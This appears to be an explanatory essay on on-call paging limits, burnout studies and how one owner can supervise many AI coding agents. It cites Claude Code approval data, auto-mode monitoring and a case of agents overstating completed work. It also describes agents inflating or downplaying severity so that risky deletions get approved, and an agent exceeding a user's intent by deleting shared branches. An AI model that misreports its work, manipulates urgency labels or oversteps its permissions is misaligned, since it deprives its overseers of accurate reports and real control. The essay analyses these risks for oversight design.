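Ines has no secondary for most of her agents' messages, and the arithmetic shows that she would gain little from extra channels. If she promised to answer her agents within five minutes, she would have to follow the rules in the top row of Google's table without the thirteen colleagues who share that duty at Google. The last step of her escalation policy therefore has to be an action the agent takes when nobody answers.

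| Default | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The next step depends on the answer and delay does little harm | Other agents may be waiting for the result |
| Continue with reversible work | The agent has other work, or can make a choice that is easy to undo | Some of the work may have to be redone |
| Let the request expire | The agent wants permission for something whose risks may change | The agent has to check again and ask again |

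Agents 4, 9 and 11 can keep writing code while they wait to test it. Agent 3 can choose the shop's time zone and record the choice, as long as nobody uses the export before Ines checks it. Agent 7's request to delete the customer records should stay open long enough for her to see it in the morning, but not for weeks, because by then another program might have started using the table and her approval would be based on outdated information.

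OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design for software that runs AI agents, allows an action only if the owner explicitly approves it. A request can end as allowed, denied, expired or cancelled. A missed deadline, an aborted task or the lack of any way to reach the owner counts as a refusal. The owner can answer from several devices, and the first answer is final. If the software restarts, it cancels pending requests so that a late approval can't authorise a task that is no longer running. The design would also correct OpenClaw's existing software, in which some settings could treat a missed deadline as approval.

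Ines could make the same mistake if she connected her agents to an ordinary paging service. "Acknowledged" means only that she has seen the request, and an optional Datadog setting can mark a request "resolved" even if she hasn't seen it, so an agent must not treat either status as approval.

Some requests have no safe default. With the leaked payment key, for example, waiting risks theft and revoking the key stops all payments. Such a leak is an emergency for the whole shop, so the page should go to the shop's on-call engineers, who can handle it as well as Ines can. The shop should also decide in advance what the agent may do if none of them answers. It might allow the agent to revoke the key after fifteen minutes, if it would rather lose a night's sales than risk theft.

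### Who sets the severity of an agent's message

At Evernote, an event's priority follows from categories the team defined, and a person decides the severity. An agent that labels its own messages takes over both decisions. Developers train agents to finish tasks, which could make the labels too high or too low. An agent might call a routine question critical to get a quick answer, or describe a risky deletion as minor so that Ines approves it without much thought. Smyth and colleagues found agents overstating how much of a file review they had completed, which is a reason for caution about their other claims.

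PagerDuty's advice to assume the worst would work badly if agents followed it. Engineers who overrate an incident lose sleep, as do their colleagues, and they have to discuss the decision in the postmortem. An agent faces neither consequence, so it could label every doubtful case severity 1.

Paging services also give the sender considerable control over urgency. Datadog treats every page sent by hand through its website or a chat program as high urgency, which is reasonable if a person has already decided that the matter can't wait. In PagerDuty, a sender that creates an incident through the API can set its urgency, overriding the service's setting. An agent with that access could phone Ines at 23:40 about a date format, even if she had set all night-time messages to low urgency.

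She can prevent this by having separate software assign the priority from facts it can check, such as the command the agent wants to run, the system it would affect and any deadline she has set. The agent's own view of the urgency would appear only in the message text. She could judge the severity herself when she reads it, as Evernote's engineers do.

PagerDuty's *Dynamic Notifications* describes a feature that raises an incident's urgency when its alerts become more severe but never lowers it. For agents, that would be a sensible precaution if an independent check set the higher rating, for instance after finding customer data in a table the agent had called empty. If the agent could raise the rating itself, one exaggerated message would be enough to wake Ines, and a later correction wouldn't lower the urgency.

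Fixed rules have weaknesses too. They can become outdated, like the misleading severity labels at Huawei, and they may not cover something as unusual as a leaked payment key. Ines could let her agents override the rules in an emergency, as PagerDuty's employees can. All twelve agents would share a limit of one override a night. She would review each use the next morning and withdraw the privilege from any agent that had woken her without good reason.

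## How much paging people can bear: Google's limits and the measurements of burnout

An escalation policy helps get each page answered, but it doesn't limit how many pages one person receives. Google therefore limits both the share of time its reliability engineers spend on call and the number of incidents in a shift. A limit on incidents alone would not be enough, because an engineer who has to stay near a laptop all weekend gives up some freedom even if no page arrives.

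### Where the limit of two incidents comes from

Google reserves at least half of its reliability engineers' time for engineering projects. On-call duty may take up to 25%, and other operational work, such as tickets, up to another 25%. With two people on call at once, the 25% cap requires a team of at least eight. In its 2018 workbook, Google advises adding a ninth, so that someone can leave the rotation for a while because of burnout or a change at home.

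The limit on incidents comes from the time they take. Google found that an average incident creates six hours of work, which includes finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing the postmortem and fixing the underlying bugs. A 12-hour shift therefore has room for two:

12 hours per shift ÷ 6 hours per incident = 2 incidents per shift

The online shop's broken checkout would use half of that allowance, however many pages it caused. Two incidents fill a shift, so an engineer who had two in each of seven shifts would work 84 hours that week. Google treats two incidents per shift as an upper bound and expects the median to be zero, meaning at least half of all shifts have no incident.

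Google's reasoning is that if one fault pages someone every day, something else will eventually break too and push the total over the limit. A rough calculation shows how often that would happen if incidents occurred independently of one another:

| Average incidents per shift | Shifts with three or more |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4%, or one in 70 |
| 1 | 8%, or one in 12 |
| 2 | 32%, or one in three |

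A team that averages two incidents a shift would therefore exceed the limit about a third of the time.

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* has the same maximum for shifts of 8 to 12 hours, but calls on-call duty a waste of engineers' time if they consistently get fewer than one event per shift. That is hard to reconcile with a median of zero. Google's chapter has a better answer to quiet shifts. Engineers can lose touch with a system that rarely fails, so the chapter says each of them should rehearse past incidents and be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

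Other companies can more safely reuse Google's calculation than its two-incident limit, because the limit depends on Google's own average of six hours per incident. A team that can deal fully with an incident in two hours could handle more of them. The rewritten 2026 edition of the book, by Murphy and colleagues, still has a chapter on being on call, and Google's page for that chapter refers readers to the workbook chapter that contains the two-incident limit.

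### What happens when a team exceeds the limit

Engineers at Google call the incident limit the Treynor limit, after Ben Treynor Sloss. In Google's podcast interview *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, Widdowson, a reliability engineer with almost 15 years at the company, says that one day with ten pages doesn't call for drastic action. He looks at the load over a longer period. If it stays too high, follow-up work piles up because the next page arrives before the engineer has written the last postmortem. The workbook recommends averaging the load over 21 days and sending the team's managers a ticket when the load passes an agreed warning level.

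If the overload lasts for something like a quarter, Google expects the team and its managers to act:

- They put measurable goals in the quarterly plan, such as fewer than five tickets a day and fewer than two paging events a shift.
- They may borrow an experienced engineer from another team, which gives the others time to fix causes.
- They correct badly configured monitoring, a common source of overload, and aim for about one alert per incident.
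- If the developers' changes are causing the trouble, both teams agree on common goals.
- In extreme cases the reliability engineers "give back the pager", and the developers take the pages until the service meets the engineers' standards. This is rare and usually temporary.

Under Google's procedure, every page goes to the engineer, even for a third incident in a shift, because customers still need the service. Managers use the limit to decide when repairs should come before new features.

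### A hypothetical team with five incidents a shift

Google's workbook illustrates overload with an invented team called Connection. Its limit is two paging incidents per shift, but for a year it has regularly received five, and a third of its shifts exceed the limit. At six hours each, five incidents create 30 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. The engineers contain the immediate damage but rarely have time to find the causes, so the same faults can return. Some engineers leave for quieter teams.

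Connection already pages only on symptoms, with thresholds based on its SLO, so relaxing its alert rules would only hide real harm to users. The workbook traces pager load to three sources:

- *Bugs in production.* The load depends on how many bugs there are, how fast new ones arrive and how long they take to find and remove. Connection is moving its software off a ten-year-old framework, and the changes cause many of its pages.
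- *Alerting.* Thresholds and new alerts affect the load, as do the reliability targets of other services that the team depends on. Some of Connection's pages come from congestion in a network that another team runs, and all Connection can do is pass the problem on.
- *Human processes.* These include how thoroughly engineers follow up, how well they record the causes of pages, and which changes they make by hand. When Connection starts to record every outage as a bug, it learns that human error is the second most common cause of new bugs. It then gives priority to automating its manual changes, because software can check a change before it reaches users.

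Google also wants teams to test a new alert before it can page anyone. The alert might email its author instead for about a week, which is usually long enough to include a software release and the week's busiest hours. The team uses the number of times the alert fires to predict how much of the pager budget it will use, then decides together whether to accept it. An alert that would have caused seven separate incidents in a week of fourteen 12-hour shifts would add half an incident per shift, a quarter of the budget.

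A similar calculation helps a team decide whether a permanent repair is worth the effort. In Google's example, the repair takes three working weeks, or 120 hours, and each page takes four hours to handle properly:

120 hours of repair ÷ 4 hours per page = 30 pages

The repair saves as much working time as it took once it has prevented 30 pages. If Connection had five incidents in every shift, it would have 70 a week, and a repair that prevented a tenth of them would make up the time spent on it in a little over four weeks. At Google's average of six hours per incident, the repair would only have to prevent 20 incidents. Both estimates count only working hours, so they leave out lost sleep and harm to customers.

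Connection is invented, so its story can't show that the method works. *Fixing On-Call When Nobody Thinks It's (Too) Broken* (Lykke, 2019) describes a real team at Hudson River Trading that received about 70,000 pages in seven years, or roughly 200 a week, and cut that to under 50 a week within a few months. Even 50 a week is more than three per 12-hour shift, which would exceed Google's limit if each page were a separate incident. As the talk's title implies, the team had grown so used to the pages that part of the work was persuading people there was a problem.

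### Do more pages make people unhappier?

*Study of Human Factors and Team Culture to Improve Pager Fatigue* (Barteneva, 2020) tested whether engineers who get more pages are less satisfied with on-call work. About 200 engineers in one organisation, in teams of 10 to 20, rated their satisfaction and described their experience in detail. The number of pages did not correlate with satisfaction.

Barteneva then shadowed teams that were satisfied despite getting many pages. Their engineers had the autonomy and the power to change the system where it mattered most. Barteneva concludes that two pages can exhaust someone who can't change anything, while someone else can get 20 and enjoy making lasting improvements.

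A later article, *Improving On-call Fatigue* (Barteneva, 2021), puts the number of engineers at about 240 and mentions a larger survey a year afterwards. Engineers on satisfied teams reviewed incident trends every week, chose what to fix and filled in a survey at the end of each shift. The article also uses a psychological model that attributes stress to novelty, unpredictability, threats to the ego and a lack of control. A page count doesn't measure any of these directly, and an engineer might find one unfamiliar fault more stressful than ten familiar ones.

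The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Neither account gives the strength of the correlation or the range of page counts, so all the teams may have had similar loads. Engineers who couldn't stand the pages may already have left the busiest teams, which would make those teams look more satisfied. Because only satisfied teams were shadowed, the study can't show whether engineers on unhappy teams had less power to change things. Satisfaction might also lead people to improve their systems, rather than the other way round.

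Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes a team whose members wrongly believed their workload was too high and suffered the same effects as if it had been. A manager who looked only at page counts would have missed the problem.

None of this undermines the two-incident limit, which is based on the time needed for follow-up. An engineer may enjoy a shift with 20 incidents and still have no time to investigate them all. A team therefore needs to track both its load and how its engineers feel.

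### What the industry surveys measure

The monitoring company Catchpoint runs a yearly survey that covers toil, the repetitive work that keeps systems running, which overlaps with paging. For *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 418 people answered the survey in July and August 2025. One question was "Around what percent of your work, on average, is toil?" The median answer was 34%, and a quarter of respondents said 50% or more.

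That median was higher than the year before. Catchpoint had already reported in its 2025 edition, based on 301 responses from July and August 2024, that the burden of operational tasks seemed to have grown for most teams, for the first time in five years.

The 2026 survey also asked, "Has AI adoption in your organization increased or reduced toil?" Among those whose organisations had adopted AI, 49% said it had reduced toil, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased it. A reduction was reported by 60% of directors but only 38% of engineers who manage nobody. More than half of all respondents were managers, directors or executives, so the overall figure may overstate how much AI has reduced toil for people who carry pagers.

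Catchpoint didn't ask how many pages or incidents people handled, or how stressed they were, so the survey can't connect pager load with burnout. People estimated their own toil in both years, and the sample may have changed between the surveys, so the rise might reflect who answered. The AI question covers every use of AI, so it doesn't separate people who supervise agents from people who use AI to search logs.

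### The strain of being available

Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of being called from the effect of having to be available. This is difficult to do by comparing different workers, because jobs with on-call duty may also be more stressful in other ways. Researchers can avoid that problem by following the same people on days with and without on-call duty.

Bamberg, Dettmers and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of On-Call Work on Well-Being*, had 31 employees of an IT service company fill in a questionnaire on four days of a week on call and four days of a week off call. While on call, the employees were more irritable, felt worse and did less socialising and housework. Their levels of cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, did not change. People who had to work during the on-call period did not differ significantly from those who didn't, but a group of 31 is too small to rule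 out a real difference.

A larger study by some of the same researchers did find a change in cortisol. *Extended work availability and its relation with start-of-day mood and cortisol* (Dettmers, Vahle-Hinz and colleagues, 2015) followed 132 people from 13 organisations for four days on call and four days not on call, and measured morning cortisol in 51 of them. After a day on call, people woke in a worse mood, and their cortisol rose more sharply after waking. Loss of control over their free time helped explain the worse mood, but not the cortisol result.

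Fradera (2015), in *The psychological toll of being off-duty but "on call"*, adds that both effects remained after the researchers accounted for the number of work calls. Most participants were men, in jobs ranging from IT to transport. They knew when they were on call, which may have influenced how they described their mood but is less likely to explain the change in cortisol.

A study that randomised the order of the nights gives stronger evidence about sleep. Ziebertz, Beckers and colleagues (2017), in *The effect on sleep of being on-call*, had students sleep at home for two nights. On one of them, chosen at random, the students were told that a call might come between 22:00 and 08:00 and that they would then have to get up and do half an hour of tasks on a computer. The researchers called only six people, so that word wouldn't spread that nobody got a call, and left them out of the results.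 The other 96 slept through a night on call without a call:

| Average | Ordinary night | Night on call |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality, rated by the student from 1 to 10 | 7.15 | 5.95 |
| Awakenings the student remembered | 1.58 | 3.05 |
| Time awake during the night, by the student's estimate | 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Awakenings recorded by a wrist sensor | 34.08 | 34.68 |
| Sleep recorded by a wrist sensor | 7 h 23 min | 7 h 27 min |

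The students thought they had slept worse, but the sensors detected no difference. Wrist sensors infer sleep from movement and may miss lighter sleep, so the students could have been right. They could also have expected a bad night and remembered it that way. The effect was concentrated in students who found being on call stressful, and in the model it was not significant for a typical student with little stress. All 96 students were aged 18 to 26 and 89 were women, so the result may not apply to engineers who have been on call for ten years.

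Studies fairly consistently find that people feel worse when they have to be available, even if nobody calls. The evidence for physical effects is less clear. *Work e-mail after hours and off-job duration* followed IT employees for a month and found no significant link between how often they handled work email after hours and their morning cortisol. However, more time away from work was associated with a smaller rise in cortisol after waking.

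These studies provide much less evidence about the extra harm from each call. A review of eight studies of people on call at home concluded that on-call work appears to reduce how much people sleep and usually how well. But according to Soon's *Does Being On Call Cost You Sleep Even When Nobody Calls?* (2026), the studies didn't separate nights with calls from nights without them. The diary and sleep studies also lasted only days, which is too short to measure burnout.

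Uncertainty seems to be part of the problem. The Australian Research Council's *Sleeping 'on-call'—or not* describes experiments in which people slept and performed worse when they didn't know whether a call would come than when they knew either way. They also slept worse when they thought they were likely to miss the alarm. An on-call engineer for a service with few incidents still doesn't know whether a page will come on any given night, so the 25% cap is useful even for a team with a median of zero incidents.

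### Three hours of questions a day

Suppose that each of Ines's twelve agents asks her three questions during an eight-hour working day, and that each takes her five minutes to read, think about and answer:

12 agents × 3 questions × 5 minutes = 180 minutes

She would spend three hours a day on the agents' questions. If they arrived at even intervals, she would get one about every 13 minutes, and her remaining five hours would be split into 36 pieces of about eight minutes each. Few people run twelve agents at once, and with two agents the questions would take only half an hour a day.

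Ines could instead answer questions in three one-hour sessions, leaving her blocks of more than an hour and a half for other work. But agents would wait about 80 minutes on average for a session to begin. If every question stopped the agent that asked it, each agent would lose around four hours of an eight-hour day. The sessions make more sense if the agents can do something else while they wait.

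Five minutes is an assumption, and Ines should replace it with her own average, as Google did for incidents. She should include the time she spends rereading the task and checking that the agent used her answer correctly. She can then work out how many agents she can supervise:

number of agents = minutes she can spare ÷ (questions per agent × minutes per question)

If she can spare an hour a day, she can run four agents. To run all twelve in that hour, she would have to cut questions to one per agent per day or answer each in 100 seconds.

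### Is a fixed limit justified?

Google's limit of two would make no sense here. Two five-minute questions would take Ines ten minutes and leave 34 unanswered, while a request to approve a large code change could alone take her an hour. A limit in minutes is easier to justify because it is based on the time she has.

A limit also has a safety purpose. Google warns that engineers under stress tend to act on habit. If an outside system caused an alert three times this week, they may assume without checking that it also caused the fourth. Ines could make the same mistake with approval requests. After nine harmless deletions and two hours of questions, she might approve the tenth without looking at which table it names. The time limit should therefore reduce the number of requests, not the time she spends on each one.

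But a strict cap on messages could do harm. The agents might use it up on questions about date formats by 10:00, so that a question about customer data couldn't reach her at 15:00. An agent that knew the cap had been reached might also guess when it should ask. It is safer to have agents record every question and to limit only how many interrupt her.

When the hour is used up, Google's approach suggests this response:

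- Urgent messages still get through, as a third incident does at Google.
- Other questions and approval requests wait for the next session, and the agents follow the defaults she has set for unanswered messages.
- Ines starts no new agent tasks that day.
- If her average stays above the limit for two or three weeks, she spends time removing the causes or runs fewer agents. As a last resort, she can stop using agents for the work that produces the most questions, much as engineers give back the pager.

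Like the 21-day average, this keeps one bad day from changing her whole arrangement. She could also test each new type of agent as Google tests a new alert, by sending its questions to a list for a week without notifying her. If the list grew by three questions a day and each took five minutes to answer, she would know to allow another 15 minutes a day before letting the agent interrupt her.

### Can the owner remove the cause?

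Barteneva's results suggest that Ines will mind the questions less if she can do something about them. She often can, by writing a permanent answer to a question that keeps coming up. If writing and testing one takes her half an hour, she recovers that time once it has prevented six five-minute questions. Suppose 12 of the day's 36 questions are repeats of four old ones. Four permanent answers would take her two hours and save an hour a day, so she would recover the time in two days.

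Like Connection, she has to record why each question came up before she can see which causes matter most. Some of them are outside her control:

| Why the agents keep asking | Who can remove the cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ines never wrote down a preference | Ines | An instruction that states which cases it covers |
| A credential keeps expiring | Whoever manages the test servers | Automatic renewal, unless the expiry is a deliberate check |
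| The model asks about trivial choices | Mainly the vendor | An instruction to choose and record the choice, or a different product |
| An agent wants to delete data | Nobody should | Keep the request, but include the exact table and the date of its last backup |

The third row is closest to Connection's trouble with the congested network. Ines can complain to the vendor, but she can't retrain the model, and an update might make it ask more often even if she changes nothing. If most of the questions she gets are of this kind, she has the burden of being on call but lacks the power to fix things, which Barteneva found on satisfied teams.

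A permanent answer can also be wrong for some tasks. For example, exports and delivery emails need different time zones. Ines should check a few results after each new instruction, since fewer questions may mean only that the agents now make the same mistake without asking.

### Being available to agents at night

Limiting the agents to waking Ines once a night would still leave her on call every night, while Google's engineers are on call at most one week in four. The diary and sleep studies didn't include people who supervise agents, but they suggest that being on call would make her feel worse even if the phone never rang.

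She could allow night calls only before an important deadline. Pages about real emergencies, such as the leaked payment key, would still go to the shop's on-call engineers. These pages would count towards the engineers' limit of two incidents, so the shop would have to test the agents' emergency rules for a week, like any other new alert.

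## Approval requests and questions in coding agents: what usage records show

The earlier figure of three questions per agent per day was invented. The best records of what agents actually ask come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which stops for a person in two ways. First, the program asks permission before certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Second, the model can end its turn with a question. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a user's message and ends when Claude finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it.

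Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Most users were therefore probably at their desks, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone like Ines, who starts her agents and goes to bed.

### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt it

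The researchers had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Question |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Question |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Question |
| To ask for a missing credential or other access | 12% | Question |
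| To get approval before acting | 11% | Approval request |

Questions outnumber approval requests by about seven to one in these records, but the count probably excludes the program's own permission prompts. The figures are rough because privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

Some of these stops are like the ones Ines could have avoided. About one in eight concerns access, as her expired credential did. Some of the choices between approaches may be as easy to change later as the time zone in Agent 3's export.

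People most often interrupt Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others interrupt because they already have the help they need or want to take the next step themselves. Preventing damage is not among the five most common reasons, so the interruption rate is poor evidence of how well people catch dangerous actions.

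Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can tell, to some extent, when it is uncertain, but acknowledges that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

### What changes with experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

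Anthropic says experienced users check fewer actions beforehand but interrupt more often because they supervise differently. New users check each action before it runs, which leaves little to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder, a news site, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let more than nine in ten turns run without interruption.

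The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the product would have left long before reaching 750 sessions. Heavy users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the rise in automatic approval may only mean that people eventually change a default setting.

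Letting the agent work until something looks wrong resembles Ewaschuk's preference for paging on symptoms. But monitoring software detects the symptom for an on-call engineer, while a Claude Code user has to be watching to notice it and interrupt, and Ines isn't watching at 01:15.

### Few questions and many corrections

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and publishes the logs, so they are early adopters who are willing to share their work sessions publicly. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

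Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work. The average session had about 13 user prompts, so a typical developer might push back six times per session and interrupt the agent once every two sessions.

Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, while Anthropic reports that Claude asks more often than people interrupt it. Both can be true, because if people interrupt one turn in twenty, Claude can ask more often than that and still ask in only a small share of turns.

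The records don't show whether agents should ask more questions. A question beforehand is less trouble than a correction afterwards, but some corrections concern plain errors that no question would have prevented, and people sometimes discover what they want only when they see a result. A language model also labelled the corrections and may have mislabelled some, although the researchers chose the model that best matched human judgments among several they tested. Still, a low number of questions clearly doesn't mean that an agent needs little attention.

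### Anthropic's employees and their agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that Anthropic employees worked with interactively were putting in six hours for every hour of human work. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports from the study that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions.

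The 80% figure may be less serious than it sounds. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and if sessions left open overnight count as waiting, the 80% includes time when people were asleep.

The agents' poor sense of urgency is the more serious problem. One engineer in the study compares them to children who sound just as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding from a cut finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents not knowing what the engineer is doing or trying to achieve. They can't tell when an interruption is worth it, which is another reason to have separate software assign the priority.

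Agents also sent messages to the wrong people. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, retells how an employee was named in a months-old document about company merchandise. Agents kept asking this person for T-shirts and mugs long after the employee's job had changed. An on-call schedule avoids this problem as long as someone keeps it up to date.

Employees responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor their agents. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Some employees built an agent that triages other agents' requests. Such an agent can merge duplicates and look up deadlines, but unless its owner tells it what matters that day, it has no more information about the owner's priorities than the agents whose requests it sorts.

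The problem with reports is their volume. Hochstein lists the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers have to choose what to read, so a report that nobody has marked for attention will probably go unread.

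Anthropic makes the agents its staff use, and one employee in the study describes constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Most other workplaces probably don't have the problem to this degree yet.

### Where the messages wait

Claude Code uses different kinds of dialogue for plan approvals and permission requests, so a user at the screen can tell them apart. A user who has walked away has trouble finding the message at all. Fortin describes a Claude Code prompt waiting in a terminal, a ChatGPT action in a browser tab, and a question from Cursor, another coding agent, in an editor the user closed an hour ago.

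Fortin writes for Kin, which sells software intended as a remedy. The software collects requests from different agents in one list, puts each agent's name first, and lets the owner answer from a phone or watch. When one app sends more than ten requests in a minute, Kin groups the rest so that the owner can answer them all at once. This is convenient for repeated failures, but with approvals, a single tap could approve a harmful deletion along with harmless ones.

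Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when an automatic safety check keeps refusing an agent's actions. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code normally asks the user. If the run has no interface for asking, Claude Code ends it. This is a safe default, but if it happened to one of Ines's agents at 23:00, she would lose the next eight hours of work on that task, including any steps that didn't depend on the refused actions.

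### A request that nearly everyone approves

In the same article, Anthropic says that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Google treats pages that get a rote response as a warning sign, and permission requests that users accept 97% of the time look very much like such pages.

The share of requests that users refused fell from 7% to 3%, which is odd. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Such rules should remove routine requests and leave the doubtful ones, so the share refused should have risen. The two articles don't explain the fall. Claude may have been making better requests, users may have been reading them less carefully, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

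Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents. A plan comes before the work, when changing direction wastes little effort, and it contains choices that only the user can make. Unlike approving most commands, reviewing a plan requires intelligence, which is one of Ewaschuk's tests for a page.

In the SWE-chat data, shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' 2 million tool calls, or about 50 per session. A few very long sessions probably raise that average, but a user who had to approve each command under the old default would still give the same answer dozens of times in an afternoon.

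### What a refusal has to save

As with Ines's deletion requests, though, a rare refusal may be worth a great deal. Suppose a person takes 15 seconds to read and answer a permission request, and three minutes for a plan. Both times are invented. The requests pay for themselves if the average refusal saves more than this:

break-even saving = number of requests × time per request ÷ number of refusals

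| Request | Refused | Time for 100 requests | Each refusal must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, earlier figure | 7 in 100 | 25 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Command, August 2026 | 3 in 100 | 25 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Plan | 39 in 100 | 5 hours | 7.7 minutes |

Eight minutes per refusal isn't much time. Users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 command requests, and answering all 1,000 takes a little over four hours. If one of those refusals keeps an agent from destroying a full day's work, the requests have saved more time than they took, even if the other 29 save nothing.

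The sum leaves out several drawbacks of asking for approval. A person who stops writing an email to approve a command loses more than 15 seconds, and the agent may have waited an hour for the answer. A person can also refuse a command by mistake and lead the agent to a worse approach. Most importantly, the sum depends on people reading what they approve.

### Approvals given without reading

Anthropic tested that assumption with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

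Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An average SWE-chat session has enough shell commands to reach 50 requests.

The testers had none of their own work at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify asking for fewer approvals. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline also fits Google's warning that tired engineers act on habit.

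These results change the sum considerably. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, which is again an invented figure, and ignore every other benefit of a refusal. The requests are then worth the time only if the average dangerous command would do more than this much damage:

break-even loss = time per request ÷ (share of commands that are dangerous × share of those that people catch)

| Dangerous commands caught | Break-even loss, in hours of work |
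|---|---|
| All | 42 |
| 17%, early in a session | 245 |
| 13.6%, the average | 306 |
| 5%, after 50 or more requests | 833 |

Someone who approves commands without reading them may need only two seconds for each, which would cut the last figure to 111 hours. But 19 out of 20 dangerous commands would then run, each with a person's approval on record. This could make matters worse if a company relies on those approvals as evidence that someone checked the commands.

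### When software answers instead

Anthropic has largely followed Google's advice to let software handle rote responses. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. A separate model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user.

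Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Clearly dangerous commands are an easy test, however. Anthropic reported that in an earlier trial, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

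Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who follow that advice do their riskiest work with manual approval.

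### Fewer requests, with time to read them

Approval requests are easier to justify if people see only the ones that matter. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a fixed rule asked Ines only about actions like those, 10,000 actions would produce 80 requests. At two minutes each, she would spend two hours and 40 minutes reviewing them. If one of the 10,000 actions was dangerous and she had a 50% chance of catching it, the reviews would be worth her time if that action would otherwise cause a loss of more than five hours and 20 minutes.

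This assumes that the dangerous action is among the 80. Some actions that can be undone, such as giving a program far more access than it needs, may still do damage before anyone notices, so automatic checks would have to cover those. The 0.8% also comes from Claude's classification of many kinds of agent, so a coding agent with access to a live database could have a very different share.

An agent can also ask less often by submitting a plan for approval. At the invented times above, Ines would need three minutes to review one plan and more than 12 to approve 50 commands one at a time, and users evidently think harder about plans. But a plan can't replace every later approval. In one of Anthropic's own recorded incidents, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and Claude deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only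 the local copies.

Agent 7's request shows the same gap. If Ines had approved a plan at 22:00 to "remove unused tables", she would have agreed to a goal without knowing which tables the agent considered unused. Deleting the customer records would still need its own request, with the table's name in it.

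## An AI operator that pages its maintainer: the escalation design of the agent Bob

Most of the questions and permission requests in Claude Code's records probably reached people at their desks, but Bob, an AI agent that looks after a small online service called gptme-cloud, sometimes has to reach its maintainer, Erik, while he is asleep. Bob detects incidents, works through playbooks and records the results in a ledger. Until May 2026, when an incident needed Erik, Bob could only add an entry to the ledger, which sat unread until he next opened his laptop. In *When to Page the Human* (2026), a blog post that sets out new rules for contacting Erik, Bob explains that this delay did no harm while the service had no real customers, but would once a real user couldn't log in at 02:00.

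The rules were a design still being tested. The incidents were invented, and there was no outcome data. Bob could not yet send the text messages that the most urgent class depends on.

### Three colours

A simple scheme would send a text message for anything severe and an email for the rest. Bob's design also takes into account how soon a person has to respond. A data leak at 03:00 needs Erik within 15 minutes, while a failed software release on a test system at 15:00 can wait until the next morning, though a crude scale might call both "high severity". The design has three classes:

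| Class | What belongs there | How Bob contacts Erik |
|---|---|---|
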